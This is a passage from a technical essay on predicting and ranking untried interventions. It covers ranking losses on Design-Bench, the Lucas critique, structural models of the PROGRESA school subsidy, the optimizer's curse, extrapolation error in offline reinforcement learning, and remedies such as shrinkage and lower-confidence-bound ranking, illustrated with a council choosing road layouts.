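Lyu and colleagues then relate Δ to distance. Their upper bound on the ranking error rises in proportion to the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the training data. The bound also includes a constant that they describe as typically small, but their proof sets it to the greatest distance between any two training designs. The bound may therefore be too high to be useful even if the near-optimal designs are close to the data. It also limits only how large the error could be, so a model with the right assumptions can still order distant designs perfectly.

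Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of distance on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally good optima. The training data were the worst 60% of sampled designs, so the models had to extrapolate to the peaks. A network trained on squared error predicted a flattened surface and missed one of the high regions. Their method, Distribution-Aware Ranking (DAR), recovered all three peaks and had the lowest ranking error at every distance. The errors grew as the comparison included worse designs from further outside the data. This fits the theory, but the test used only one smooth function and varied the distance of the worse designs, not the near-optimal ones.

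### Is it better to train on pairs than on values?

Ordinary training penalises each prediction for its distance from the recorded value. A *ranking loss* instead penalises the model for putting recorded options in the wrong order. DAR treats the top fifth of past designs as near-optimal and trains mostly on pairs made up of one near-optimal design and one from the rest.

Lyu and colleagues claim that ranking losses provably outperform squared error under certain conditions, including a small γ and a moderate distribution shift. For a model trained on values, they derive the bound

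ranking error ≤ (8/γ²)(MSE<sub>train</sub> + 2R′ + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m)),

where MSE<sub>train</sub> is the mean squared error on the training data and R′ is the equivalent of R for squared error. When γ is small, the factor 8/γ² is very large.

This bound has no shift term because its proof in the appendix assumes that half of the training designs come from the near-optimal set and half from the rest. Real datasets may contain no near-optimal designs, and without the assumption the bound would need a shift term too. The missing term therefore doesn't show that training on values is immune to unfamiliar designs. The bound for pairs does not rely on this assumption, so the two results describe different situations.

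Even two bounds for the same situation would not show which method is better, because a bound is only an upper limit on the chance of a mistake, and the actual chance may be far lower. In the roundabout example, the bound was 0.32 and the actual chance of a mistake was 0.0002. Another method with a bound of 0.1 could easily make more mistakes.

The claim therefore depends on experiments, mainly on Design-Bench, a set of design problems. Each method proposes 128 designs and receives the score of the best one, so it can do well even if its first choice is poor. The table compares two methods trained on values with two trained to rank. Gradient ascent starts from a known design and repeatedly changes it to raise the prediction. BDI is a more elaborate value-based method, and RaM is Tan and colleagues' ranking method. Higher scores are better.

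| Task | Gradient ascent (values) | BDI (values) | RaM (ranking) | DAR (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.273 | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.853 | 0.941 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Superconductor | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.506 |
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.646 | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.686 |

DAR had the best average rank of the seven methods in Lyu and colleagues' comparison, at 1.6, followed by RaM at 2.6. The abstract mentions twenty existing methods, but the results table contains only six, without gradient ascent or BDI. Many of the gaps are small. On the longer DNA sequences, DAR leads RaM by 0.011, while the standard deviation of DAR's score across runs is 0.056. Raising one of DAR's settings from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers its score on this task to 0.634, below that of gradient ascent. Lyu and colleagues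 chose settings that had the best average ranks on the same five tasks, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

The scoring can be unreliable on some Design-Bench tasks. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) examined two tasks, not among these five, where a learned model scores the designs. It found that comparisons between methods could reflect randomness in that model's training.

These methods differ in more than their losses. To isolate the effect of the loss, Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with a ranking loss in nine existing methods and rescaled the predictions. Of the 45 combinations of method and task, 37 improved, six stayed the same and two got worse, with a median gain of 1.7%. Gradient ascent on the ant task improved only from 0.273 to 0.280, so the loss explains very little of RaM's lead there.

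Tan and colleagues acknowledge that no theory shows that ranking losses generalise better outside the training data, but they identify one situation where such losses help. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and the data are (1, 1), (1.9, 3.7), (2.1, 4.5) and a badly corrupted point, (2, −12). A straight line fitted by squared error slopes downwards, which reverses the order, while a line fitted with their ranking loss slopes upwards. Minimising absolute instead of squared errors also gives an upward slope, so a ranking loss isn't necessary to solve this problem.

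Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more closely. They copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted kind of action, and let the agent finish the task. One controller was trained to predict the outcomes. A second was also trained with a ranking loss that compared actions from the same decision point, which cancelled out the difficulty of the task. The second controller chose better actions in 250 of 330 splits of the data and raised a combined score for success, cost and serious errors by an average of 0.031. All the splits drew on the same 82 families of tasks, and the evidence for the gain was weaker after accounting for this. In 89 new families, the full controller showed no clear advantage over simpler ways of choosing actions.

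Such training requires outcomes for several options in the same situation, and a council that only has records of undisturbed junctions doesn't have them. If it trained on pairs of ordinary moments instead, it could learn that a quiet Sunday is better than a Friday rush hour without learning how a roundabout compares with a turning lane.

A ranking loss can also make the order worse. Suppose a new layout saves 10 seconds on four days out of five and adds 100 seconds on the fifth. On average it adds 12 seconds, but it is faster in most day-by-day comparisons. The loss that Liu and colleagues use would favour this layout, while a model trained with squared error would learn the correct average. They prove that this kind of reversal can occur when each comparison uses a single run. Single runs were also unstable in practice, with the best action changing at 345 of 725 decision points over three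 rounds of labelling.

In this example, as with the corrupted data point, a rare, extreme result affects a ranking loss less than it affects squared error. This helps if the result is a recording error but hurts if it is a real traffic jam.

Finally, a model trained only to rank produces scores without units. Adding 20 to every score, or doubling them all, leaves the order unchanged. A council could learn from such a model that a roundabout should work better than a turning lane, but not whether it would save 2 seconds or 20, so the council couldn't tell whether the roundabout would be worth the cost of building.

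## What if the agents change their behaviour after the intervention?

An intervention changes which behaviour gives high returns, so agents may stop behaving as they did in the records. OBOE's players kept the same policies, so its results show only how well an edit works before agents adapt. Given time, each agent relearns a policy to suit the modified environment. Each new policy changes the conditions that the other agents face, so the group may take much longer to settle into a stable pattern. The same candidate can rank first at one of these stages and last at another.

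### A wall with a gap

Suppose five players share a patch of apples, with a few more apples scattered elsewhere. As in Harvest, the apples in the patch regrow only if some remain. When the patch is open, the players strip it quickly and each collect 100 points. A planner can leave the patch open or surround it with a wall that has one or two gaps. The table shows the collective return in this invented game.

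| Candidate | Same policies | One player relearns | Group settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with one gap | **700** | 480 | 440 |
| Wall with two gaps | 600 | **600** | 480 |
| Do nothing | 500 | 500 | **500** |

With one gap, the detour slows the players at first, so more apples regrow and each player collects 140. Then one player learns to stand in the gap and fire at anyone who approaches. The guard collects 200, while the other four keep walking into the beam and collect 70 each. Eventually the four give up on the gap and gather the scattered apples. Any one of them would gain by doing this alone, but together they strip those apples too and collect only 60 each.

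With two gaps, the detour is shorter and each player collects 120. A single guard would gain nothing, because the rest would use the other gap. But if two players each guard a gap, they get 150 each and the other three get 60 each.

The agents might never reach that last pattern. If nobody guards, no agent can gain by guarding alone, so the return stays at 600. Both patterns are *equilibria*, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Which wall is best in the long run therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents reach, and the rules of the game don't determine that.

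The best choice also depends on how long each stage lasts. If the first two stages take 10 episodes each and the guarded pattern lasts for the next 80, the wall with two gaps averages 504, compared with 500 for doing nothing and 470 for the wall with one gap.

### The Lucas critique

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) reports that in 1953 Jacob Marschak described predicting the effects of untried policies as one of the hardest problems facing empirical economists. How much an analyst needs to know depends on how new the policy is. If a country has tried several levels of minimum wage, its records may be enough to predict the effect of another. But a country that has never subsidised schooling has no records of how subsidies affected attendance. Marschak argued that to predict the effects of a new policy like this, the analyst needs to know the structure behind people's behaviour,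 such as the preferences and constraints that stay the same when the policy changes.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), credited Marschak with anticipating his criticism of the large forecasting models that governments used. These models had the form

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, ε<sub>t</sub>),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy, θ is a set of numbers that describe behaviour, and ε is chance. Forecasters estimated θ from past data, then changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decision rules, and that the best decision rule depends on what people expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes θ as well as x.

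Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment shows how large the error can be. The yearly cost of using a machine is its price plus interest, minus its value a year later. With interest at 14% and depreciation at 15%, a $100 machine costs $114 − $85 = $29 a year. A 10% credit lowers the price of a new machine to $90. If firms expect the credit to continue, it also lowers the value of a used machine next year, because buyers could get a new one for less. The table applies his formula to this credit, ignoring taxes on profits.

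| What firms expect | Yearly cost without credit | Yearly cost with credit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent once introduced | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the extra investment is proportional to the fall in cost, so switching on a temporary credit has about 4.5 or 7 times the effect of introducing a permanent one, although firms receive the same $10 per machine. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating every change as permanent. A ranking that includes "a 10% tax credit" as a candidate is incomplete unless it specifies what firms will expect. Similarly, drivers might sit in queues if the council closes a lane for a week, but find another route if the closure is permanent.

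A reliable pattern can also disappear when expectations change. In Lucas's model of inflation, sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they partly mistake the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own product. Suppose sellers expect the usual 2% inflation, and each percentage point above that raises output by 0.5%. Output is then 1% above its trend in years with 4% inflation. A model fitted to these records would predict a lasting gain from keeping inflation at 4%, but the gain disappears once sellers expect 4%.

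Lucas argued against relying on an old model until people adapt, because some responses are immediate and slower ones still belong in the evaluation of a policy. But in one of his examples, an old model would still predict people's average spending correctly, because random additions to their income that average zero change how much their spending varies but not its average. He also thought economists could predict responses to rules that people understand in advance, but not to a series of unannounced decisions.

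### Predicting choices under new rules

*Structural estimation* tries to recover what stays the same when a policy changes. An analyst models what people want and what limits their choices, and estimates the model's unknown quantities from people's past behaviour. The analyst then solves for the choices that would suit those people best under the new rules.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tested this approach on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. The final version appeared in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data from control families and to data collected from families in the programme villages before the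 payments began, so they used no data on how anyone responded to a subsidy.

School was free, so the data contained no differences in fees either. But a child at school gives up a wage, and those wages did vary. In a simplified version of the model, a family values school at α + ε, where ε varies between families with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. The child attends if this value exceeds the wage w. With a subsidy of b, the probability of attending is

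P(school) = Φ((α − w + b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of 20 pesos therefore has the same effect as a wage that is 20 pesos lower. Suppose 60% of children attend where they could earn 100 pesos a week, and 70% attend where they could earn 80. Paying 20 pesos in the first place should raise attendance there to 70%. For a payment of 40 pesos, the fitted curve gives 79%, even if no child in the data faced a wage as low as 60. That figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

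In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works. The couple considers how these choices affect later years. The estimation used 1,362 control households and 1,949 from the programme villages, all without farm produce to sell.

For girls aged 12 to 15 in families that received the subsidy, the model predicted 74.9% attendance, and actual attendance was 74.4%. For boys it predicted 77.1%, and the actual figure was 76.3%. The model was less consistently accurate about the effect of the subsidy. It predicted an effect of 10.1 percentage points for girls in the programme villages, within the range of 7.9 to 10.3 that the experiment gave under different methods of calculation. It predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experiment found smaller ones, most of them not statistically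 significant, so the accurate forecast of boys' attendance was a poor guide to how well the model predicted the change. Among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, the model overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare untried subsidies. The table gives the predicted long-run gain in girls' average schooling.

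| Candidate | Gain in years | Cost per family |
|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy | 0.54 | About 26,000 pesos |
| Half the payments | 0.27 | Less than half the original |
| Double the payments | 1.01 | More than double the original |
| Payments from sixth grade only | About 0.38 | Under 16,000 pesos |
| The same, with payments 43% higher | 0.68 | Same as the original |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade | Under 0.54 | About 50% above the original |
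| 5,000 pesos a year without conditions | About 0.11 | About ten times the original |

At equal cost, moving the money to later grades gives about a quarter more schooling than the original design. Most children would attend the earlier grades without payments, but in the model these payments raise family income, so older brothers and sisters have less need to work. Dropping them doesn't reduce the gain in one-child families, but reduces it by 29% in families with four children. An analyst who considered each child separately would miss this effect.

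The experiment tested only the original subsidy, and only in the short run, so the ranking of the other subsidies depends on the model. The model lets families adapt to a subsidy but holds child wages fixed. Todd and Wolpin expect those wages to rise as more children attend school, which would draw some children back to work, so their forecasts of attendance may be too high for a programme that covers the whole country.

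### Intervals for people who are only roughly rational

Structural estimates usually assume that people choose perfectly and that the analyst has described their aims correctly. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) introduces a method, RMAC, for measuring how much a prediction can change if these assumptions are only nearly true. RMAC allows each agent to fall short of its best possible result by up to ε, under both the old rules and the new ones. It then searches for the highest and lowest outcomes consistent with the data and this allowance.

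"Ranking Untried Interventions with Learned Predictors of Agent Returns" tests its method on 1,000 simulated bids from auctions with two bidders. Each bidder values the item between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The seller wants to know what would happen if the winner paid the losing bid instead. The standard prediction is that average revenue would be 0.33.

Even ε = 0.01, which Peysakhovich and colleagues equate with a 4% departure from perfect choice, gives a wide interval. A bidder who bids too low by Δ loses only about Δ²/2 on average, because the mistake matters only when the two bids are close. But if everyone bids too low by Δ, revenue falls by about Δ. With ε = 0.01, Δ can reach √0.02, or 0.14, which is over 40% of the predicted revenue. Revenue could fall further if the bidders also bid too much in the original auctions, because they would then value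 the item less than the analyst thinks. More data would not remove this uncertainty.

The method can also handle records that don't reveal what people want. The Boston mechanism, a system for assigning school places, gives as many pupils as possible the school they list first. Suppose three pupils all value schools A, B and C at 5, 4 and 0. An equal chance of each school is worth 3 on average, so a pupil may list B first to be sure of getting 4. In the records, this pupil looks the same as one who really prefers B.

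Peysakhovich and colleagues compared the Boston system with one in which pupils choose in a random order and have no reason to misstate their preferences. Using records from the Boston system, their predictions for a switch to random order ranged from more honest lists to no difference. Welfare usually fell in these predictions, but not always. For a switch from random order to Boston, they always predicted less honest lists. An analyst can therefore sometimes tell which of two rules is better by some measure without knowing by how much.

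These intervals may still be too narrow. Finding the exact limits is computationally hard, and the faster algorithm that Peysakhovich and colleagues propose can miss more extreme cases. RMAC also assumes that agents' mistakes reduce their payoffs only slightly, while real people can keep making mistakes that reduce their payoffs a lot.

### Trying rules on simulated players

Researchers can also train simulated players to respond as people do, without first working out what those people want. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2022) used such players to design a sharing rule for an online investment game. Each participant started with some money and chose how much to contribute to the group, and the rule determined how to divide the proceeds. Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win votes,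 then let people play under both this rule and one that humans had designed. A majority voted for the learned rule.

The University of Exeter (2022), one of the institutions involved, explained that the rule paid players according to how much they gave relative to what they had. Suppose one player gives 5 of 10 coins, another gives 2 of 2, and the 7 coins grow to 10.5. Dividing the 10.5 in proportion to the coins given would pay the first player 7.5 and the second 3. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their coins that each gave, as the rule does, would pay them 3.5 and 7. The rule therefore helps players who start with less and penalises those who could give but don't.

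DeepMind's 2025 study of how people share a common resource took a similar approach. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) relates this kind of work to the larger problem of designing rules for setting prices and taxes and for counting votes.

Simulated players can copy habits that no economic theory includes, and using them means researchers don't have to assume that a group reaches equilibrium. But the players learn from people's behaviour under particular rules and may respond unrealistically to very different rules. Testing the winning rule on people guards against adopting a bad one, but doesn't show whether the simulation ranked the rejected rules correctly. People in an online game also have much less time to find loopholes than people who live under a tax system.

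### When agents respond to the prediction

Agents can also change their behaviour because they know how a planner makes predictions. Suppose the council pays for work at whichever junction has the longest predicted delay, and its model uses the number of complaints as an input. Complaints normally rise with delays, so they improve its predictions. But once residents learn how the council decides, they can complain more even if delays stay the same.

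*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) analyses such situations as a game between a leader, who chooses a prediction rule, and a follower, who sees the rule and changes some of its inputs. In the paper's example, an insurer sets premiums by predicting claims from a car's colour and its safety features. A driver can lower the prediction by adding safety features or by picking a different colour, but only the safety features lower the real risk.

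A small calculation shows how much this can harm the council. Let the delay be Y = X + ε, where X is the effect of traffic, and let the complaints be Z = Y + η. The errors ε and η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

- **Traffic only.** The best prediction is X, with a mean squared error of 1.
- **Traffic and complaints.** The best prediction is X + (Z − X)/2, which halves the error to 0.5.
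- **The same rule after residents add 10 to Z.** Every prediction rises by 5, and the error becomes 0.5 + 25 = 25.5.

The council could protect itself by using only the causes of delay, but that may discard useful information. If Z came from a camera that residents can't influence, the council could safely keep it. Kühne and colleagues use the term *stable blanket* for the set of inputs that captures as much of this safe information as possible. They prove that, for two common types of follower objective, a predictor based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based only on direct causes.

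These results assume that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same, and they don't cover extrapolation beyond the training data. They could help the council choose which junction to improve without residents manipulating the choice, but they wouldn't help it predict how drivers will behave on the town's first roundabout.

### Structural models or learned predictors?

The few direct comparisons have mixed results. In one that Todd and Wolpin describe, a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire in 1982, and a structural model fitted to earlier data predicted departures better than a standard statistical model. In a study of young men's careers, though, a structural model forecast white-collar employment better and blue-collar employment worse. The lottery study also favours models of behaviour, since economic theories transferred better than flexible methods to unfamiliar choices,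 but its participants did not have to adapt to one another.

A structural model can fail because its author leaves out something that agents will discover. If players in the model of the apple game can only walk and collect, solving for their best behaviour will never produce a guard. Todd and Wolpin also chose the form of the families' preferences partly by how well it fitted the data, so a good fit to those data was weak evidence that the form was right.

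A predictor trained on undisturbed records reflects what agents do now but not what they will learn later. This is less of a problem if some of the records come from places where agents have already adapted. Records from a town whose roundabouts have been open for ten years can show how experienced drivers behave, including those who changed their routes, but not how drivers behave in the first few weeks. For a lane closure that lasts one afternoon, current behaviour may be a better guide than a theory of how drivers eventually respond.

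Randomised tests like Mexico's are extremely rare, according to *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*. The paper instead suggests estimating the model without a group that lives under a very different policy, then checking whether it predicts that group's behaviour. For example, a council could fit a model to junctions without speed cameras and test it on junctions that have them. Such a test is weaker evidence than an experiment, since the council probably put cameras where drivers were already behaving differently.

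## What happens when the top-ranked option is the one carried out?

The option with the highest predicted return usually turns out worse than predicted, because choosing the highest prediction favours options that the model has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the errors in the estimates average zero.

The proof is short. Let b be the option that is truly best and c the one with the highest estimate. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, which on average equals b's true value. That value is at least as high as c's. Therefore

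E[estimate of c] ≥ E[estimate of b] = value of b ≥ E[value of c].

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If three options have the same true value and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. If the true values are 1 apart, the best option ranks first 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave this average as 0.22 because of a mistake in a simulation, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes.

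### How much is gained by choosing?

Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ<sub>v</sub>. The model's estimate of each is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ<sub>e</sub>. Any error that all the candidates share is left out here, since it doesn't affect the choice. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(σ<sub>v</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²), so the highest of n estimates is on average

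√(σ<sub>v</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²) × M<sub>n</sub>,

where M<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.51 for 100.

Only part of a high estimate reflects a high true value. With normal distributions, a candidate with estimate m has an expected true value of km, where k = σ<sub>v</sub>²/(σ<sub>v</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²). Multiplying the winner's expected estimate by k gives

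expected true value of the winner = r × σ<sub>v</sub> × M<sub>n</sub>,

where r = σ<sub>v</sub>/√(σ<sub>v</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²) is the correlation between estimates and true values. A candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, so this is also the expected gain from choosing with the model. The table shows the results when σ<sub>v</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub> are both 1, which makes r about 0.71.

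| Expected value | 16 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's estimate | 2.50 | 3.55 |
| Winner's true value | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| True value of the best candidate | 1.77 | 2.51 |

If one unit is 10 seconds per driver, a council that picks the top-ranked of 16 layouts expects to save 25 seconds but saves 12.5. With 100 layouts, it saves about 5 seconds more, but the gap between expected and actual savings also grows by about 5 seconds. A longer list therefore still helps when the errors are equally large for every candidate. A perfect model with 16 candidates would do about as well as this model with 100.

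Researchers who run experiments usually call the effect the *winner's curse* but measure it in different ways. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares the winner's estimate with both the winner's own true value and the true value of the best option. With 16 candidates, the first gap is 1.25 and the second is 0.73, and the difference between them, 0.52, is the regret.

### Drift towards the least familiar options

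A model usually makes larger errors on candidates unlike its training data. Suppose a list has ten familiar candidates, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and some unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. True values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so the unfamiliar candidates are no better on average. In the last row of the table, the search extends to much stranger candidates, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10.

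| Candidates | Chance that an unfamiliar one wins | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar | 0% | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 10 familiar, 1 unfamiliar | 30% | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 familiar, 100 unfamiliar | Almost 100% | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 10 familiar, 10,000 very unfamiliar | Almost 100% | 38.7 | 0.38 |

A single unfamiliar candidate has a one-in-eleven chance of being the best, but the predictor ranks it first 30% of the time. With 100 unfamiliar candidates, the top-ranked option is almost always one of them, and carrying it out gives a worse result than if the analyst had considered only familiar candidates.

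This makes searching a huge design space riskier than choosing from a short list. A council comparing five layouts has at most a few strange ones, while a program that searches every possible arrangement of kerbs and lanes will examine mostly strange ones. The further it searches, the larger the errors it can find. Even if the errors of the 10,000 candidates had stayed at 3, the winner's true value would have been 1.22, still below the 1.38 from the familiar ten. The result would be worse still if strange designs tend to be bad, as most random road layouts presumably are.

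### Why a second model may not help

Scoring the winner with a second model, trained on separate data, removes the bias if the errors come only from random noise, but not if both models make the same mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a treatment whose level runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily to 1 at a level of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a level of 1. A straight line fitted to data from randomly chosen levels has a mean squared error of only 0.003, but it predicts an outcome of 0.995 at the highest level, where the true outcome is 0. A second straight line fitted to new data would give the same wrong answer.

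Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations in the United States, using data built so that no assignment policy could raise employment. Standard methods still predicted gains of around 60%. Studies of the real problem had used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since estimated them without relying on a model's predictions.

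That alternative uses only people who received the option the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. It requires every option to have had some chance of being chosen in the records, so it cannot evaluate a town's first roundabout. Many researchers rely on models instead. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and reported its benefit. They found that 53 calculated the benefit with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy.

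### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from fixed records and cannot try anything out. Many methods learn a *Q-value*, the predicted return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. They train it towards the target

reward + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum favours overestimated actions, and each update carries the overestimate back to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds 1 point of bias at every step and γ is 0.99, the total bias B settles where B = 0.99(1 + B), which gives 99 points. OBOE avoided this build-up because its networks predicted the rest of the episode's reward directly, so it took a maximum only once, when it chose the edit.

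Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the unrealistic values that networks give to unfamiliar actions *extrapolation error*. They trained agents on three kinds of records from Hopper, a simulated robot. In one test, one agent learned by acting and a second learned from the same data without acting. The second did much worse in every trial. In another test, the records came from an expert, but the agent soon began choosing actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. An offline agent cannot correct such estimates the way an acting agent does, by trying an overrated action and learning from the poor result.

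Their solution, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second network to propose actions similar to the recorded ones, and picks the highest-ranked of those. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a version of it on Atari video games. This version did better than the other offline algorithms, which had done worse than the policy that generated the data.

Many later methods are *pessimistic*, meaning they lower the predicted value of actions with little data. This approach is still active in 2026. For example, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses it to avoid actions with high but unreliable values during training.

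### Designs that exploit the model

Researchers in offline design optimisation have the same problem. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use the term *objective hacking* for when a search exploits a model's mistakes in regions without data. A comparison of 25 methods by Qian and colleagues shows how much damage this can do. It uses the same five *Design-Bench* tasks (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) as the earlier test of ranking losses, and again counts only the best of each method's 128 designs.

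| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent, lowest of several models | COMs (conservative) | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
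| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

On both robot tasks, even the best of gradient ascent's 128 proposals was worse than a design already in the data. COMs, which trains its model to make conservative predictions for unfamiliar designs, avoided this failure. But it scored 0.05 less than gradient ascent on superconductors, where less conservative extrapolation worked better.

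UGTL, Qian and colleagues' own method, had the best average rank. It links recorded designs into paths from poor designs to better ones, then trains a network to continue such paths. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search with no special protection against unfamiliar designs, had the highest average on the ant task, 1.71. Its ant scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.75), and it scored only 0.725 on the D'Kitty task. Keeping the search near the recorded designs would have prevented the poor D'Kitty result, but might also have ruled out the exceptional ant designs.

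### Shrinking the estimates

The remedies can lead to different choices from the same predictions. In this invented example, the council has a model's prediction of how many seconds each layout would save per driver compared with doing nothing, and an estimate of the standard deviation of each prediction's error. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Candidate | Predicted saving | Error | Shrunk estimate | Prediction − 1 × error | Prediction − 2 × error | Prediction − 4 × error |
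|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Retimed lights | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 | **2** | −2 |
| Turning lane | 9 | 4 | **7.2** | **5** | 1 | −7 |
| Full roundabout | **25** | 22 | 2.9 | 3 | −19 | −63 |

*Shrinkage* moves each estimate towards the average that the analyst expected before seeing any predictions. Each shrunk estimate in the table is the prediction multiplied by the factor k from earlier, assuming that true savings average 0 with a standard deviation of 8. For the roundabout, k is 64/(64 + 484), or 0.12.

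If the assumptions are right, the winner's shrunk estimate is correct on average, so we should expect no disappointment. Shrinkage leaves the order unchanged when all errors are the same size, but it can change the choice when they differ, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out.

Shrinkage also makes an excellent unfamiliar option look mediocre. Suppose a roundabout would save 25 seconds and the model predicts exactly that. Its estimate still shrinks to 2.9 seconds, so the council builds the turning lane instead.

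Correct shrinkage also requires knowing how large the predictor's errors are outside the data. In the earlier example with 100 unfamiliar candidates, estimates should be multiplied by 0.8 for familiar candidates and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. The winner's expected true value would then be at least 1.38. But an analyst who measured the errors only on familiar cases would multiply every estimate by 0.8. The unfamiliar candidate that ranked first before shrinkage would still win, with a shrunk estimate of about 6.3 and an expected true value of 0.79.

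Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the results are also sensitive to the assumed average and spread, perhaps especially after selection. They work at Meta, which runs many online experiments, and propose a method that adjusts the shrinkage for each one. A council with no record of earlier changes would have to guess how much such changes typically save.

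### Ranking by a lower bound

Another approach is to rank by a *lower confidence bound*, the prediction minus a multiple of its estimated error. This has a useful guarantee. Suppose each prediction m<sub>i</sub> is within Γ<sub>i</sub> of the true value v<sub>i</sub>. If c has the highest value of m − Γ and b is the best option, then

v<sub>c</sub> ≥ m<sub>c</sub> − Γ<sub>c</sub> ≥ m<sub>b</sub> − Γ<sub>b</sub> ≥ v<sub>b</sub> − 2Γ<sub>b</sub>.

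The regret is therefore at most 2Γ<sub>b</sub>, however badly the model misjudges the other options. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a similar result for policies that make many decisions in a row, provided the penalties are large enough to cover the errors. If the best option is the roundabout, Γ<sub>b</sub> is so large that the bound on regret is of little use.

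*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares ranking by lower bounds (pessimism), by plain estimates and by upper bounds. With suitable settings, all three have nearly the best possible worst-case regret. Lower bounds do well if the records cover at least one good option thoroughly, but upper bounds do better if the records cover only the bad options. The first situation is much more common if the well-recorded options are a random selection. But a council with records of only the present layout is probably considering changes because that layout works badly, so the selection isn't random.

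Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two options. One is known to succeed half the time, and the data contain nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty, an agent always chooses the known option, even if the other would always succeed. Their alternative trains an agent on many models that fit the data, so that it learns to try the unknown option briefly and keep it if it works. Across 33 datasets, this did about as well as leading pessimistic methods, and it was strongest on poor-quality data. A council could test retimed lights in this way because they are easy to change back, but it could not do so with a full roundabout.

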